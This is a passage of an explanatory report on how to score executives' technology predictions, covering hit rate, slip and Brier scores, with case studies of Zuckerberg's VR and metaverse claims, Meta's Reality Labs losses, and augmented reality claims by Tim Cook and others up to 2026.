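# Executive predictions about new technologies: the record on crypto payments, the metaverse, AR and VR, and what it shows about forecast accuracy

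## How to score a prediction made by a company leader

Heads of large companies often publicly predict how many people will use a technology, what it will replace, and by what year. They do so in speeches, interviews, podcasts and calls with financial analysts. Past predictions have covered virtual reality headsets, computerized glasses, digital currencies, self-driving cars and artificial intelligence. Investors, job seekers and governments have acted on many of these predictions.

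The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines a technology forecast as a prediction of the "invention, timing, characteristics, dimensions, performance, or rate of diffusion" of something useful. Executives mostly predict when a technology will arrive and how far it will spread. They usually use the simplest method the report describes, which is to rely on a single expert's intuition. Forecasters sometimes call the result a "genius forecast", and the report describes it as particularly vulnerable to bias. According to the report, a forecast can also be valuable without being accurate, if it leads someone to a better decision. That is true of some of the predictions examined below, but outsiders can check a prediction's accuracy and usually can't tell how it affected the company's decisions.

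### What makes a statement checkable

In this report, a prediction, or forecast, is a statement about the future that someone can later check. It needs a claim (what will happen), a threshold (how much of it must happen) and a deadline (the date by which it must happen). Ideally the speaker also states a confidence, such as 80%. Without that number, an observer can tell whether the forecast came true but not how overconfident the speaker was.

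Forecasting contests have detailed rules for wording questions because participants quarrel over badly worded ones. *Question writing and submission guidelines*, from the public forecasting website Metaculus, tells authors to define their terms, specify units, name an authoritative source and write the date into the text. Each question should also pass the psychologist Philip Tetlock's "Clairvoyance Test", meaning that a clairvoyant could say definitively whether the event happened. "Will the US decline as a world power?" fails because two people who could both see the year 2050 might still disagree. Metaculus suggests replacing it with several narrower questions, such as whether the US will lose first place in the International Monetary Fund's annual ranking of economies before 2050. *Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from the forecasting firm FutureSearch, similarly recommends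 care with the threshold, the source of truth and the deadline.

Precise scoring rules can also give the wrong result. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a question on whether North Korea would launch a missile by a certain date. North Korea did launch one, but the question resolved as "no" because the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense, which never came. Anyone who scores an executive's prediction can make the same mistake by holding the speaker to a technicality that no listener had in mind.

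### Forecasts and their neighbors

Much of what executives say about the future is not a forecast. Suppose the head of a delivery-drone company made these five statements in one interview in 2024.

| Kind of statement | Invented example | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | "By the end of 2027, drones will carry one in ten US parcels. I'd put that at 80%." | Score it. |
| Goal or plan | "We aim to have 5,000 drones in service by the end of 2027." | An intention. A miss means that the company fell short of its plan. |
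| Hope | "I'd love to live in a city without delivery vans." | A wish, with no view on how likely it is. |
| Sales talk | "Our drones will change how the world shops." | No threshold and no date, so nothing to check. |
| Official guidance to investors | "We expect revenue of $400 million to $430 million in 2027." | Checkable, but about the company's accounts and not about a technology. |

In US securities law, the U.S. Code's *§ 78u–5* classes both revenue projections and "the plans and objectives of management" as forward-looking statements. Investors who sue over such a statement generally lose if the company labeled it as forward-looking and attached meaningful warnings, or if the investors cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. The statute also does not require companies to update these statements, so a company's silence about a date it once predicted does not mean that its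 managers still believe in it.

Tesla's statements about the Model 3 show how a goal can become a forecast. In May 2016 Tesla said it planned to build 5,000 of the cars a week by the end of 2017. In October 2017 it announced that it had missed its third-quarter goals, and a month later it postponed the 5,000-a-week target. Shareholders sued. A&O Shearman's *Northern District of California Dismisses Securities Class*, a law firm's summary of the case, quotes the trial court's view that securities laws "do not punish companies for failing to achieve targets". The appeals court agreed that the figure was a plan or objective, according to Simpson Thacher's *Ninth Circuit Projected Timelines Concerning a New Product Are Forward-Looking Statements* (2021). But the investors had also complained that Tesla kept repeating that it was on track. For scoring purposes, "we aim to" states an intention,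 while "we are on track to" is a forecast, whatever protection the law gives it.

Vague sales talk, which the law calls puffery, is hard to sue over as well as hard to score. In September 2024 a federal judge dismissed a suit over statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, about driver-assistance technology. According to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024), the judge found most of the statements protected as forward-looking, too general to sue over, or not false when made. The order, which Electrek quoted, relied on the rule that "vague, generalized assertions of corporate optimism" cannot mislead, because no reasonable investor would rely on them. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tesla, Elon Musk End Investor Autopilot Accusations on Appeal* (2025).

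### Hit rate and slip

A forecast resolves when its deadline passes or its outcome becomes certain. Until then, it is open. The hit rate is the share of resolved forecasts that came true by their deadline. If an executive has made 12 forecasts, of which three came true on time, four did not and five are still open, the hit rate is three in seven, or 43%.

In a hit rate, a forecast that came true a month late counts the same as one that never came true. Slip, the time between the deadline and the date the predicted event happened, distinguishes the two. If the drone executive had named the end of 2022 and drones had reached a tenth of parcels in June 2025, the slip would be two and a half years.

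Slip gets harder to measure when the speaker moves the deadline by repeating the forecast with a later date, either after missing the first date or shortly before. Someone who says "next year" ten years in a row and is right only the tenth time has one hit in ten, but anyone who remembers only the latest forecast will count one in one. The scorer should keep the original date on record and measure slip from it.

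### Calibration and the Brier score

When speakers attach probabilities to their predictions, their confidence can be checked too. A forecaster is well calibrated if stated confidence matches results, so that things called 80% likely happen about 80% of the time. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it did not, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* explains. A score of 0 is perfect, and 1 is the worst possible.

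Suppose an executive makes ten forecasts, gives each a 90% probability, and sees six come true. Each success adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and each failure adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 6 × 0.01 + 4 × 0.81 = 3.30, and the average is 0.33. Someone who knew nothing and said 50% every time would have scored 0.25, because the gap is always 0.5. The executive therefore did worse than that person despite being right more often than not. At 90% confidence, at least eight of the ten forecasts must come true to beat 0.25, and seven would tie it. Had the executive said 60% each time, which was the true frequency, the score would have been 0.24.

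The meteorologist Glenn Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not game. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), he complained that they were "hedging" or "playing the system" by choosing whatever forecast the grading scheme favored over the one they believed. Squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome removes that incentive. If an event has a 60% chance, a forecaster who states probability p can expect a score of 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², which is smallest when p is 0.6. Stating a higher or lower probability makes the expected score worse.

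Brier's own examples were forecasts of rain. His scale runs to 2 because he added up the gaps for "rain" and "no rain", so his figures are halved here. Ten actual forecasts scored about 0.10. It had rained on three of the ten occasions, so a forecaster with no skill who gave 30% every time would have scored 0.21. That 30% is a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. A forecaster shows skill by scoring better than the base rate would. In a separate series of 85 rain forecasts that Brier examined, it rained half the time when the forecaster had put the chance at 80% or more.

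Small samples limit what these scores can prove. Someone whose 90% forecasts are right 90% of the time will get six or fewer out of ten right only about once in 80 tries, so the executive above was almost certainly too confident. But the same person will get eight or fewer right about a quarter of the time, so a score of eight wouldn't show overconfidence. It takes well over a hundred resolved forecasts to distinguish a forecaster who is right 70% of the time from one who is right 60% of the time, and hardly any chief executive has made that many checkable ones.

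### Why executives' words are hard to score

Executives rarely give probabilities and instead say that something "will" happen. Treating "will" as 100% would be unfair, since few people who say it mean that no other outcome is possible. It would also make the Brier score equal to the share of misses, because every hit would score 0 and every miss 1. Hit rate and slip are therefore the only usable measures for most of the predictions below.

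Company leaders seldom define their terms. "Mainstream" can mean that 10% of households use a technology, or 60%. "Self-driving" can mean a car that steers on a highway while the driver watches, or a car with nobody in it. Leaders who leave such words undefined can often find a meaning that makes their prediction correct.

The harder problem is motive, because a chief executive who describes the future is usually also trying to raise money, hire engineers or sell something. The National Research Council committee warned forecasters to expect bias in data from sources with a specific interest in how others interpret it, and a company leader talking about the company's own market is a clear case. Metaculus tells question writers to avoid harmful self-fulfilling questions, where the forecast could influence the event. An executive's forecast is often meant to influence the event, since a product's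 chances improve if enough investors and developers believe it will have a billion users. A leader who privately gives a project a 30% chance of success therefore has good reason to say in public that it will succeed. The public record shows what leaders said, but it is weaker evidence of what they believed, which researchers have tried to measure with surveys.

### Two traps in lists of bad predictions

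Technology talks often include lists of famous wrong predictions. USENIX's *Who said that?* is typical and has five wrong predictions: an IBM chairman who sees a world market for "maybe five computers", a computer maker who sees no reason for anyone to want a computer at home, a film studio founder who doubts that anyone wants to hear actors talk, a patent official who thinks that everything has already been invented, and Bill Gates of Microsoft on computer memory.

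A list of failed predictions leaves out the ones that came true. Five failures could come from ten predictions or from five thousand, so the list cannot give a hit rate or show that experts or executives are usually wrong. To measure how often they are wrong, someone has to collect forecasts first and look up the outcomes afterwards, as several studies of technology forecasts have done.

The other problem is that some of the quotations have no recorded source. *A fine job of debunking bogus quotes* (Bott, 2005) recommends an article by another writer, who counted about half a dozen quotations that people in the industry use all the time and concluded that only one was real.

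The Gates line is the best documented of the doubtful ones. In 1981, Gates supposedly defended the 640 kilobytes of working memory available on IBM's new personal computer by saying that "640K ought to be enough for anybody". In *Quote*, Shapiro (2010), the editor of the *Yale Book of Quotations*, traces the line back through the trade magazine InfoWorld. The famous wording appears there in January 1990, and a paraphrase appears in 1988. A 1985 editorial quotes Gates as saying, of the time when the limit was set, that "we thought nobody would ever need that much memory", but gives no occasion or date for the remark. Shapiro reads this earlier version as a matter-of-fact account of early thinking, milder than the later boast.

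Gates has repeatedly denied saying the line, including in a mid-1990s newspaper column and a 2001 magazine interview, both quoted by Channel Daily News. Asked on stage in February 2025, Gates answered "No, I never did", according to a transcript from The Singju Post. These denials are weak evidence because the quotation embarrasses him. The University of Waterloo Computer Science Club's *Tech Talks* page hosts a recording of a 1989 talk by Gates. A reply to Lincity's *Did Bill Gates say 640k ought to be enough for everyone* (2011), a question on a question-and-answer site, quotes Gates saying in that talk that the limit had felt like enough freedom for ten years, and that people began to see it as a real problem after about six. Gates volunteered this ordinary misjudgment of timing, but it cannot be scored because it is a recollection, not a dated forecast.

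An accurate quotation can still mislead. Ken Olsen, the founder of Digital Equipment Corporation, said in 1977 that there was no reason for any individual to have a computer at home. Channel Daily News noted that Olsen later said he meant computers that control a house, not personal computers.

### The scoring rule

Every case that follows gets the same treatment. It starts with the speaker's exact words and the date on which they were said or published, so that a misquotation has less chance of slipping in. Next comes the deadline. Where the speaker gave a range, such as "five to ten years", the later end counts. Then comes the outcome as of December 2026, and last a verdict:

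- Came true: the thing happened by the deadline.
- Late: it happened after the deadline, and the slip is given.
- Missed: the deadline has passed and the thing has still not happened.
- Open: the deadline lies ahead and the outcome is not yet certain.
- Too vague to score: the words lack a threshold or a deadline, or could mean several things with different outcomes.

Only the first three verdicts count toward a hit rate, and "late" counts as a miss. A forecast whose deadline has moved is scored against its original date first. Goals, hopes and sales talk are included where they help explain a forecast, but they are labeled as such and get no verdict.

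## Mark Zuckerberg on virtual reality and the metaverse

Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook and still runs the company, which renamed itself Meta in October 2021. From 2014 he presented virtual reality (VR), in which a headset replaces what the wearer sees with a computer-generated scene, as the technology that would follow the smartphone. In 2021 he shifted his emphasis to the metaverse, a set of shared, lasting virtual worlds in which people would meet, work and shop. Reporters have often treated his best-known claim, that the metaverse would reach a billion people, as a prediction, though his original wording was more careful.

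### Claims for VR, 2014 to 2017

On March 25, 2014, Facebook agreed to buy Oculus VR, a two-year-old headset maker with no consumer product, for about $2 billion in cash and shares. In its announcement, Facebook (2014) described VR as "a strong candidate to emerge as the next social and communications platform", and Zuckerberg said Oculus "has the chance to create the most social platform ever". Neither statement can be proved wrong, since nobody could later show that VR had not been a strong candidate in 2014. The release closed with a legal warning that VR was "an emerging and unproven technology".

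Zuckerberg was bolder in a post about the purchase, which ISPR's *Zuckerberg on the future of Oculus VR and “feeling truly present”* (2014) reproduces. "This is really a new communication platform," he wrote, and "one day, we believe" this kind of immersive technology would "become a part of daily life for billions of people". The forecast has a rough threshold, but "one day" sets no deadline, so it is too vague to score.

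In January 2017, Zuckerberg said Facebook could end up spending more than $3 billion over the following decade to improve VR and bring it to a mass audience (Vanian, 2017, *Facebook CEO Mark Zuckerberg To Spend Billions More On Virtual Reality*).

Zuckerberg first gave the figure of a billion people that October, at Facebook's annual VR conference. "We're setting a goal: We want to get a billion people in virtual reality," he said, according to Phillip Tracy of the Daily Dot, who noted that Zuckerberg gave no date. The industry had shipped 6.3 million VR devices in 2016, according to the research firm SuperData, so a billion users would have required about 160 times that year's output. The scoring rule excludes goals, and without a date the statement could not have been scored as a forecast either.

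### A forecast, a goal and a hope in 2021

The first claim with a deadline came in July 2021. In an interview that the technology critic Dave Karpf later quoted, Zuckerberg said he expected people to shift from seeing Facebook as "primarily being a social media company" to seeing it as a metaverse company within five years, or by July 2026. He gave no number, but a natural test is whether most people think of the company first as a metaverse business.

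Zuckerberg's July 2021 forecast that people would come to see Meta as a metaverse company missed. In the three months to June 2026, Meta took in $60.8 billion, of which $59.4 billion came from advertising (Meta, 2026). Reality Labs, the division that makes its VR and augmented reality (AR) products, brought in $431 million, or 0.7%. Meta also stopped describing itself as a metaverse company. Zuckerberg's short statement at the start of each year's results was about "building the metaverse" in 2022 (Meta, 2022), then about AI, short videos and a "Year of Efficiency" in 2023 (Meta, 2023). It mentioned the metaverse again, alongside AI, in 2024 (Meta, 2024), but glasses instead in 2025 (Meta, 2025). The January 2026 statement also left out the metaverse and mentioned "personal superintelligence", the company's phrase for very capable AI that serves an individual (Meta, 2026).

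Three months after that interview, Zuckerberg repeated the figure of a billion people in softer wording. On an October 2021 call, he told investors that "Our goal is to help the metaverse reach a billion people", according to Blockworks' *Facebook CEO*. The article's summary recast this goal as something he had "predicted" for the next decade. Days later, Meta's *Founder's Letter, 2021* (2021) announced the company's new name and expressed the "hope" that the metaverse would "reach a billion people" within ten years. By then, Zuckerberg also hoped, it would carry digital commerce worth hundreds of billions of dollars and provide work for millions of developers and creators.

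The letter on Meta's own page words Zuckerberg's most famous metaverse prediction as a hope, so this report does not judge it right or wrong. The same letter announced that the company would be renamed after the idea and declared that "we will be metaverse-first, not Facebook-first", which gave investors, developers and job applicants good reason to think he considered the outcome likely. But a founder can sensibly invest heavily in an unlikely outcome if the potential payoff is large enough. Zuckerberg might have made the same investment and written the same sentence whether he saw a 20% or a 90% chance of owning the next computing platform, so we can't tell from the letter how likely he thought it was.

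Even if the sentence is read as a forecast, it can't be judged before October 2031, and may be hard to judge then. Zuckerberg conceded in Stratechery's *An Interview with Mark Zuckerberg about the Metaverse* that there was "a lot of ambiguity around what the metaverse means". The letter doesn't say whether "reach" means trying a virtual world once or visiting it every day, or whether the commerce figure is yearly or cumulative. It lists phones and computers as ways to enter the metaverse, alongside VR headsets and AR glasses, which add computer-generated images to the wearer's view of the real world. It also says that no single company will create the metaverse, so other firms' virtual worlds would count. A popular phone game would qualify on the loosest reading, but not on the one most people took from Meta's film of holograms and headsets.

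### What Reality Labs has cost

Meta began publishing separate results for Reality Labs in the last quarter of 2021, with figures going back to 2019. The division's operating loss is the amount by which its costs exceeded its revenue, before interest and tax.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | $1.1 billion | $6.6 billion |
| 2021 | $2.3 billion | $10.2 billion |
| 2022 | $2.2 billion | $13.7 billion |
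| 2023 | $1.9 billion | $16.1 billion |
| 2024 | $2.1 billion | $17.7 billion |
| 2025 | $2.2 billion | $19.2 billion |
| January to September 2026 | $1.3 billion | $12.8 billion |
| Company forecast for all of 2026 | | $18 billion to $19 billion |
| Company forecast for 2027 | | about $15 billion |

The figures for 2020, 2021, 2024, 2025 and the first half of 2026 come from Meta's results. Those for 2022 and 2023 come from ForkLog, a cryptocurrency news site, and Fortune (2023) reported the same loss for 2022. The figures for the third quarter of 2026 and the two company forecasts come from Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026), which covered Meta's October call with investors. Reality Labs lost $4.13 billion on revenue of $443 million in the third quarter.

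From 2020 to 2025, Meta's Reality Labs division lost about $83.5 billion on revenue of about $11.8 billion, or roughly $7 for every dollar of revenue. By the end of September 2026, its total loss since 2020 had passed $96 billion. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) gives a lower total, close to $88 billion by mid-2026. That fits a count that starts in the last quarter of 2020.

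Reality Labs' revenue more than doubled in 2020 and doubled again in 2021, which gave some support to the optimism in Zuckerberg's founder's letter that year. Growth then stopped. Revenue was slightly lower in 2025 than in 2021, while the division's yearly loss nearly doubled.

Zuckerberg's 2017 spending estimate was literally correct, since more than $3 billion did go into the project. But Reality Labs lost more than that in 2019 alone, and about $101 billion from 2019 to September 2026. That total overstates the cost of VR because it includes AR and smart glasses, and Meta doesn't publish a split. Even if VR accounted for only a third of the losses, it cost more than ten times Zuckerberg's figure.

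Meta's short-term forecasts about the same division have been far more accurate. In early 2024 it told investors that Reality Labs' losses would "increase meaningfully", and they rose by 10%. In January 2026 it said the year's losses would be similar to those of 2025, and the October forecast was slightly lower. Meta was forecasting its own budget a year ahead, so this accuracy doesn't show whether it can predict how many people will want a headset.

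Meta's advertising business has paid for these losses. They equaled 18% of the operating profit from its apps in 2021 and 19% in 2025, a share that barely changed because the profit grew almost as quickly as the losses. A company without such a business would have had to give up years earlier.

### Headsets, Horizon Worlds and the retreat

Meta does not publish headset sales, so outsiders have to estimate them. Karpf put sales of the Quest 2, Meta's most popular headset at the time, at 15 million in October 2022. He owned one and had worn it about four times. Even if every buyer was a different person and kept using the headset, that would be 1.5% of a billion people.

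Later figures suggest that Meta's headset business is shrinking. According to GamesBeat's *Meta reports $19.2 billion in losses for its Reality Labs “metaverse” division*, sales of Meta's smart glasses more than tripled in 2025. Reality Labs' total revenue rose by only 3%, so headset revenue almost certainly fell. In October 2025, Android Central's *Reality Labs, taxes hit Meta hard in Q3 2025 earnings* warned of a weak holiday season because Meta had no new Quest to launch. The division's fourth-quarter revenue was 12% lower than a year earlier. Revenue fell again, by 6%, in the third quarter of 2026, and Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, attributed the drop to lower Quest sales.

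Horizon Worlds was supposed to be the metaverse itself, an app in which people meet as cartoon-like avatars and build virtual rooms and games. In October 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported from internal documents that it had fewer than 200,000 monthly users. Meta had originally aimed for 500,000 by the end of that year. These figures are old and count people who came through VR, before Meta turned to phones, but they date from the year after Zuckerberg's founder's letter, when Meta was promoting the app hardest.

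Meta cut back on VR in January 2026, laying off about 10% of Reality Labs' staff (more than 1,000 people, according to GamesBeat) and closing three VR studios. Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would direct "most of our investment towards glasses and wearables going forward" and would concentrate on "making horizon a massive success on mobile". The company planned to make VR profitable over the coming years. In October Zuckerberg went further and said that in VR the company would "only ship new devices when we have major breakthroughs". The 2017 goal was to get a billion people into VR headsets, but Meta now plans to offer its virtual worlds on phones.

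### What outsiders predicted

Gartner, a research firm that sells technology forecasts to businesses, was also optimistic. In February 2022 it predicted that by 2026 a quarter of all people would spend at least an hour a day in the metaverse for work, shopping, education, social life or entertainment. This forecast is much easier to score than any of Zuckerberg's because it specifies a share of people, a duration and a year. It missed, and the few weeks left in 2026 cannot change that. A quarter of the world is about two billion people. Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Meta's other apps together had 3.6 billion daily users in June 2026, so more than half of that audience would need to spend an hour a day in virtual worlds for the forecast to come true. Gartner's definition of the metaverse covered any device, so online games on phones and computers count, but even the biggest of those have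 daily audiences far below two billion.

The estimates of the metaverse's market size are for 2030, so they can't be checked yet. The consultancy McKinsey wrote in June 2022 that the metaverse could generate up to $5 trillion in value by then. A few months earlier, the bank Citi had suggested a market of $8 trillion to $13 trillion. Both estimates would be hard to prove wrong. "Up to $5 trillion" is consistent with any smaller number, and Citi was describing an addressable market, the amount a business might compete for, which need not match what anyone spends. Meta's Reality Labs had revenue of $2.2 billion in 2025. Meta is only one seller, but according to Output Lag it has the largest base of VR headsets in use.

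Some sceptics also named a year. Karpf had already written an essay for *WIRED* criticizing VR when Zuckerberg gave the July 2021 interview, which made the essay unexpectedly timely. Karpf then wrote that within five years the metaverse would either become real or prove a huge and costly mistake for Facebook, and admitted that readers might one day laugh at the doubts. In October 2022, on the day Meta presented a $1,500 headset called the Quest Pro, Karpf made a set of predictions for 2026:

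- The metaverse would not be "much of anything". This came true. Meta's own retreat is the best evidence.
- VR would "stay a niche hobbyist product". This came true on any ordinary meaning of niche.
- AR and mixed reality, which blends computed objects into a view of the real room, would struggle to find meaningful uses. This is too vague to score, because "struggle" has no threshold.
- Companies that staked their fortunes on the metaverse would go broke or "execute a significant pivot". This came true for Meta, which pivoted.

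Karpf deserves credit for naming a year in public, which few critics did. But by October 2022 Meta had spent a year and more than $10 billion with little to show for it, so the prediction was easier to make than it would have been in 2021. One correct critic and a list of flops are also not enough to estimate how often sceptics or executives are right. Karpf did allow that people might use some kind of head-worn display in fifty years.

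### The case for waiting until 2031

Zuckerberg's defenders can point out that the founder's letter covers a decade, and only half of it has passed. The letter also named AR glasses as one of the ways into the metaverse, and the losses in the table include spending on glasses as well as VR. If glasses become common and people use them to share virtual spaces, some of the $96 billion will look like an early investment in the right product. On the October 2026 call, Zuckerberg said that holographic glasses for everyday wear have to begin with VR technology, according to IT之家's *Meta CEO扎克伯格：长期烧钱的Muse和Reality Labs终于盈利在望* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site.

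This defence justifies the spending better than the forecast. The letter was about virtual worlds, and glasses that play music, take photographs and answer questions may sell well without anyone entering one. Meta's reasons for expecting smaller losses have also changed. They now depend on AI making its devices more useful, according to IT之家, and Meta told investors that it would slow its spending on VR to put AI first.

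Meta's next VR product is a pair of glasses weighing about 100 grams, connected by cable to a small separate computer. Meta showed them in September 2026 and plans to sell them from spring 2027 for $1,299.99. Their uses include a courtside seat at a game, which Zuckerberg also promised in his 2014 post. In the founder's letter, he said Meta would sell its devices at cost or at a subsidized price so that more people could have them. Meta has not announced a new Quest, so for the metaverse to reach a billion people by October 2031, most of them would have to use phones or much cheaper glasses. The letter's wording allows for both.

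## Tim Cook and others on augmented reality

Tim Cook, who ran Apple from 2011 to 2026, argued for years that augmented reality (AR), the overlay of computer images on the real world, would matter as much as the smartphone. He sounded surer of this than Zuckerberg, who had attached a number and a decade to his hope for the metaverse, but Cook never named a year.

### What Cook said

In July 2016, when the phone game Pokémon Go was a hit and iPhone sales were falling, Cook told investors that Apple was "high on" AR for the long term, according to Fortune's *Tim Cook Wants to Reassure Investors That Apple Is Ready* (2016).

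In a public conversation with Senator Orrin Hatch in Utah on September 30, 2016, Cook predicted that "a significant portion of the population of developed countries" would have AR experiences every day, "almost like eating three meals a day", and that all countries would eventually follow. On timing, he said only that "AR is going to take a while" because the technical problems were hard. The World Economic Forum's *Apple CEO Tim Cook thinks augmented reality will become central* (2016) reproduces the remarks.

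Cook also said a successful device would have to be socially acceptable to everyone in the room. He thought few people would accept being "tethered to a computer" or "enclosed in something", since "we're all social people at heart". For that reason, he expected AR to become much bigger than VR.

Cook made similar claims for years afterwards. In February 2017 he called AR "a big idea like the smartphone", as Fortune (2017) reported, and in Dublin in January 2020 he predicted that it would "pervade our entire lives". The table applies the scoring rule to the main claims, including two from the June 2023 press release in which Apple (2023) announced its Vision Pro headset.

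| Date | Claim | Deadline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | Many people in developed countries will use AR every day | None | Too vague to score |
| September 2016 | Operating systems will support AR "in the not-too-distant future" | Loose | Came true: Apple added AR tools to the iPhone's software in September 2017 |
| September 2016 | VR is "not going to be that big, compared to AR" | None | Too vague to score |
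| January 2020 | AR will "pervade our entire lives" | None | Too vague to score |
| June 2023 | Vision Pro marks "the beginning of a new era for computing" | None | Too vague to score |
| June 2023 | Vision Pro will go on sale in the US "early next year" | Early 2024 | Came true: February 2, 2024 |

Both forecasts that came true were about Apple's own products, and Cook knew what its engineers were working on. Like Meta's forecasts of its own budget, they are weak evidence of an ability to predict how the public will behave.

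### What a forecast without a deadline is worth

Nobody can prove Cook's main forecast wrong, because a defender can always say that AR needs more time. Counting such forecasts only when they come true inflates the hit rate.

Each year that passes without the predicted change is still evidence against an undated forecast. Suppose that in 2016 an investor gave AR a 50% chance of ever becoming a daily habit, and thought that if it did, it was equally likely to arrive in any of the next 30 years. After ten years without it, a probability of 0.5 × 20/30 = 0.33 remains on AR, against 0.5 on "never", so the investor's estimate should fall to 0.33 / 0.83, or 40%. An investor who also started at 50% but expected AR within 15 years, if at all, should be down to 25%. If Cook had said "within ten years", his forecast would have been wrong, but he gave no date, so the size of the drop depends on the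 timing each investor assumed.

Cook's conditions for success are the most useful part of the Utah talk. They may be easier to check than his undated forecast as a whole, because companies have since sold several devices that either met them or failed to meet them.

### Google Glass, HoloLens and Magic Leap

Google Glass was a spectacle frame with a camera and a tiny screen above one eye. In February 2013 Sergey Brin, Google's co-founder, promoted it as an alternative to looking down at phones, which he called "emasculating". That April Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, told the BBC that a consumer product was "probably a year-ish away". Anyone in the US could buy the $1,500 test version from May 2014, so Schmidt was about right if that counts as a consumer product. But many people disliked having a stranger's camera pointed at them, and Google stopped selling Glass to the public in January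 2015, saying the project was "graduating" from its research lab. Google sold a workplace version from 2017 to 2023.

In January 2015 Microsoft unveiled HoloLens, a headset with transparent lenses that make three-dimensional images appear in the room. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, described it as one of the rare moments when a new category of product appears. That July he told the BBC that HoloLens was a "five-year journey" that would start with developers and businesses. He didn't say what the five years would lead to, so the forecast can't be scored. Microsoft sold a $3,000 developer version from 2016 and a $3,500 business model from 2019, but no consumer version. It ended production in 2024, and in 2025 the defense company Anduril took over its troubled program to build headsets for the US Army.

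Magic Leap, a Florida startup, raised more than $2 billion before it sold anything. Its founder, Rony Abovitz, presented its first headset as the start of "spatial computing", a phrase Apple later used for Vision Pro. The headset went on sale in August 2018 for $2,295. The news site The Information reported in 2019 that Abovitz had first wanted to sell a million headsets in a year, that colleagues had talked him down to 100,000, and that the company sold about 6,000 in the first six months. In April 2020 Magic Leap cut about half its staff and turned to business customers, and Abovitz soon stepped down.

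### Apple's Vision Pro

Vision Pro covers the eyes and uses cameras to show the wearer the surrounding room, with apps floating in it. Cook compared its arrival to those of the Mac and the iPhone. The price started at $3,499, and the headset ran for up to two hours on an external battery connected by cable. In 2016 Cook had said that few people would accept being tethered or enclosed, and Vision Pro came close to both. Apple evidently saw the social problem, since it added an outer screen that shows the wearer's eyes when somebody approaches.

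Apple doesn't publish Vision Pro sales. The research firm IDC estimated that Apple shipped 390,000 in 2024 and expected 45,000 more in the last quarter of 2025, according to Slashdot's *IDC Estimates Apple Shipped Just 45,000 Vision Pros Last Quarter*, a summary of a Financial Times article. At the starting price, the 2024 shipments would be worth about $1.4 billion, a tiny amount for Apple. But when Apple announced the headset, the analyst Dan Ives expected it to sell only 150,000, according to Liedtke (2023), in *Tim Cook says Apple’s new $3,500 goggles bring a ‘new dimension’*.

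iDrop News' *Is Apple Giving Up on the Vision Pro?* argues that Apple roughly met its own plan, because it had reportedly cut its production target from as many as 800,000 to about 400,000. That defense depends on when Apple made the cut, and accounts differ. The Financial Times put it in the summer of 2023, before launch. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo put it in April 2024, after disappointing early sales, in which case the lower target was a response to weak demand and hitting it proves little.

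Apple then scaled back the Vision Pro. The headset's manufacturer stopped production at the start of 2025, according to IDC, and Apple cut its digital advertising for the headset by more than 95% in the US and Britain. In October 2025 it released a version with a faster chip. In August 2026 it cut about 100 jobs from the group behind the headset, and the layoffs also affected Vision Pro staff elsewhere in the company, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Vision Pro Layoffs Were Broader Than First Reported* (2026).

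Reports conflict on whether a Vision Pro successor is coming. In June 2026, *Apple to Scrap Vision Pro Successor and Focus on Smart Glasses* (PYMNTS, 2026) reported that Apple had dropped one. In September, *Apple's Next Vision Headset on 'Life Support,' Says Report* (Quintet, 2026) reported that Apple had scrapped four designs but was still working on another, with no guarantee of releasing it. *Apple's Next Vision Pro On 'Life Support' As Meta Raises The Stakes* (Velasco, 2026) reported that many Apple stores sell no Vision Pros in a given month. Much of this comes from one journalist, Mark Gurman of Bloomberg, and Apple has not confirmed it.

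Cook's successor, John Ternus, defended the headset that month by comparing it to the first personal computers (Christoffel, 2026, *John Ternus just gave the best defense yet for Vision Pro*). The comparison has no deadline either. According to MacTechNews' German article *Apples Smart Glasses schon im Sommer 2027?*, Ternus doubted during development that the headset would find much of a market. If that is right, a chief executive's public optimism can be a poor guide to private belief.

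### "It has moved to business use"

Google and Magic Leap both turned to business customers after their devices sold poorly to consumers. Apple also pointed to business demand when Cook told investors in May 2024 that more than half of the hundred largest US companies had bought Vision Pro units, which could mean as few as 51 headsets.

A warehouse worker or surgeon may find a headset useful even if nobody would wear it in public, and Google's workplace version of Glass outlasted the consumer version by several years. But business sales don't make a forecast about consumers correct. They should be judged against a separate forecast, with its own threshold and deadline. Google and Microsoft also eventually discontinued their business headsets. Business use is a better defense for Microsoft, because Nadella named businesses as early customers from the beginning. The others made it their main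 argument only after their consumer forecasts had failed.

### The glasses that sold

Meta and EssilorLuxottica, the French-Italian company that owns Ray-Ban, found a mass market with their Ray-Ban Meta glasses, which went on sale in October 2023 from $299. They look like ordinary glasses but have a camera, microphones and speakers, and connect to an AI assistant. EssilorLuxottica had sold 2 million pairs by February 2025, according to its *Q4/FY 2024 Results* (2025). Its *Q4/FY 2025 Results* (2026) reported sales of more than 7 million AI glasses in 2025. UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* put the total since launch at about 9 million. The 2025 figure is roughly 18 times the number of Vision Pros that Apple shipped in 2024.

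Growth in wearables slowed in 2026. EssilorLuxottica's wearables revenue rose 20% in the third quarter, after adjusting for exchange rates, to €486 million, according to ABC Bourse's *EssilorLuxottica ralentit moins que prévu au 3e trimestre* (2026). That total includes the company's Nuance Audio hearing glasses and is about 6.5% of group revenue. In North America, wearables grew by less than 10%. *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, noted that sales of the Meta glasses had slowed from earlier in the year and that investors worried about privacy and sales expectations. The glasses have not made Meta's Reality Labs division profitable.

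### Do smart glasses count as augmented reality?

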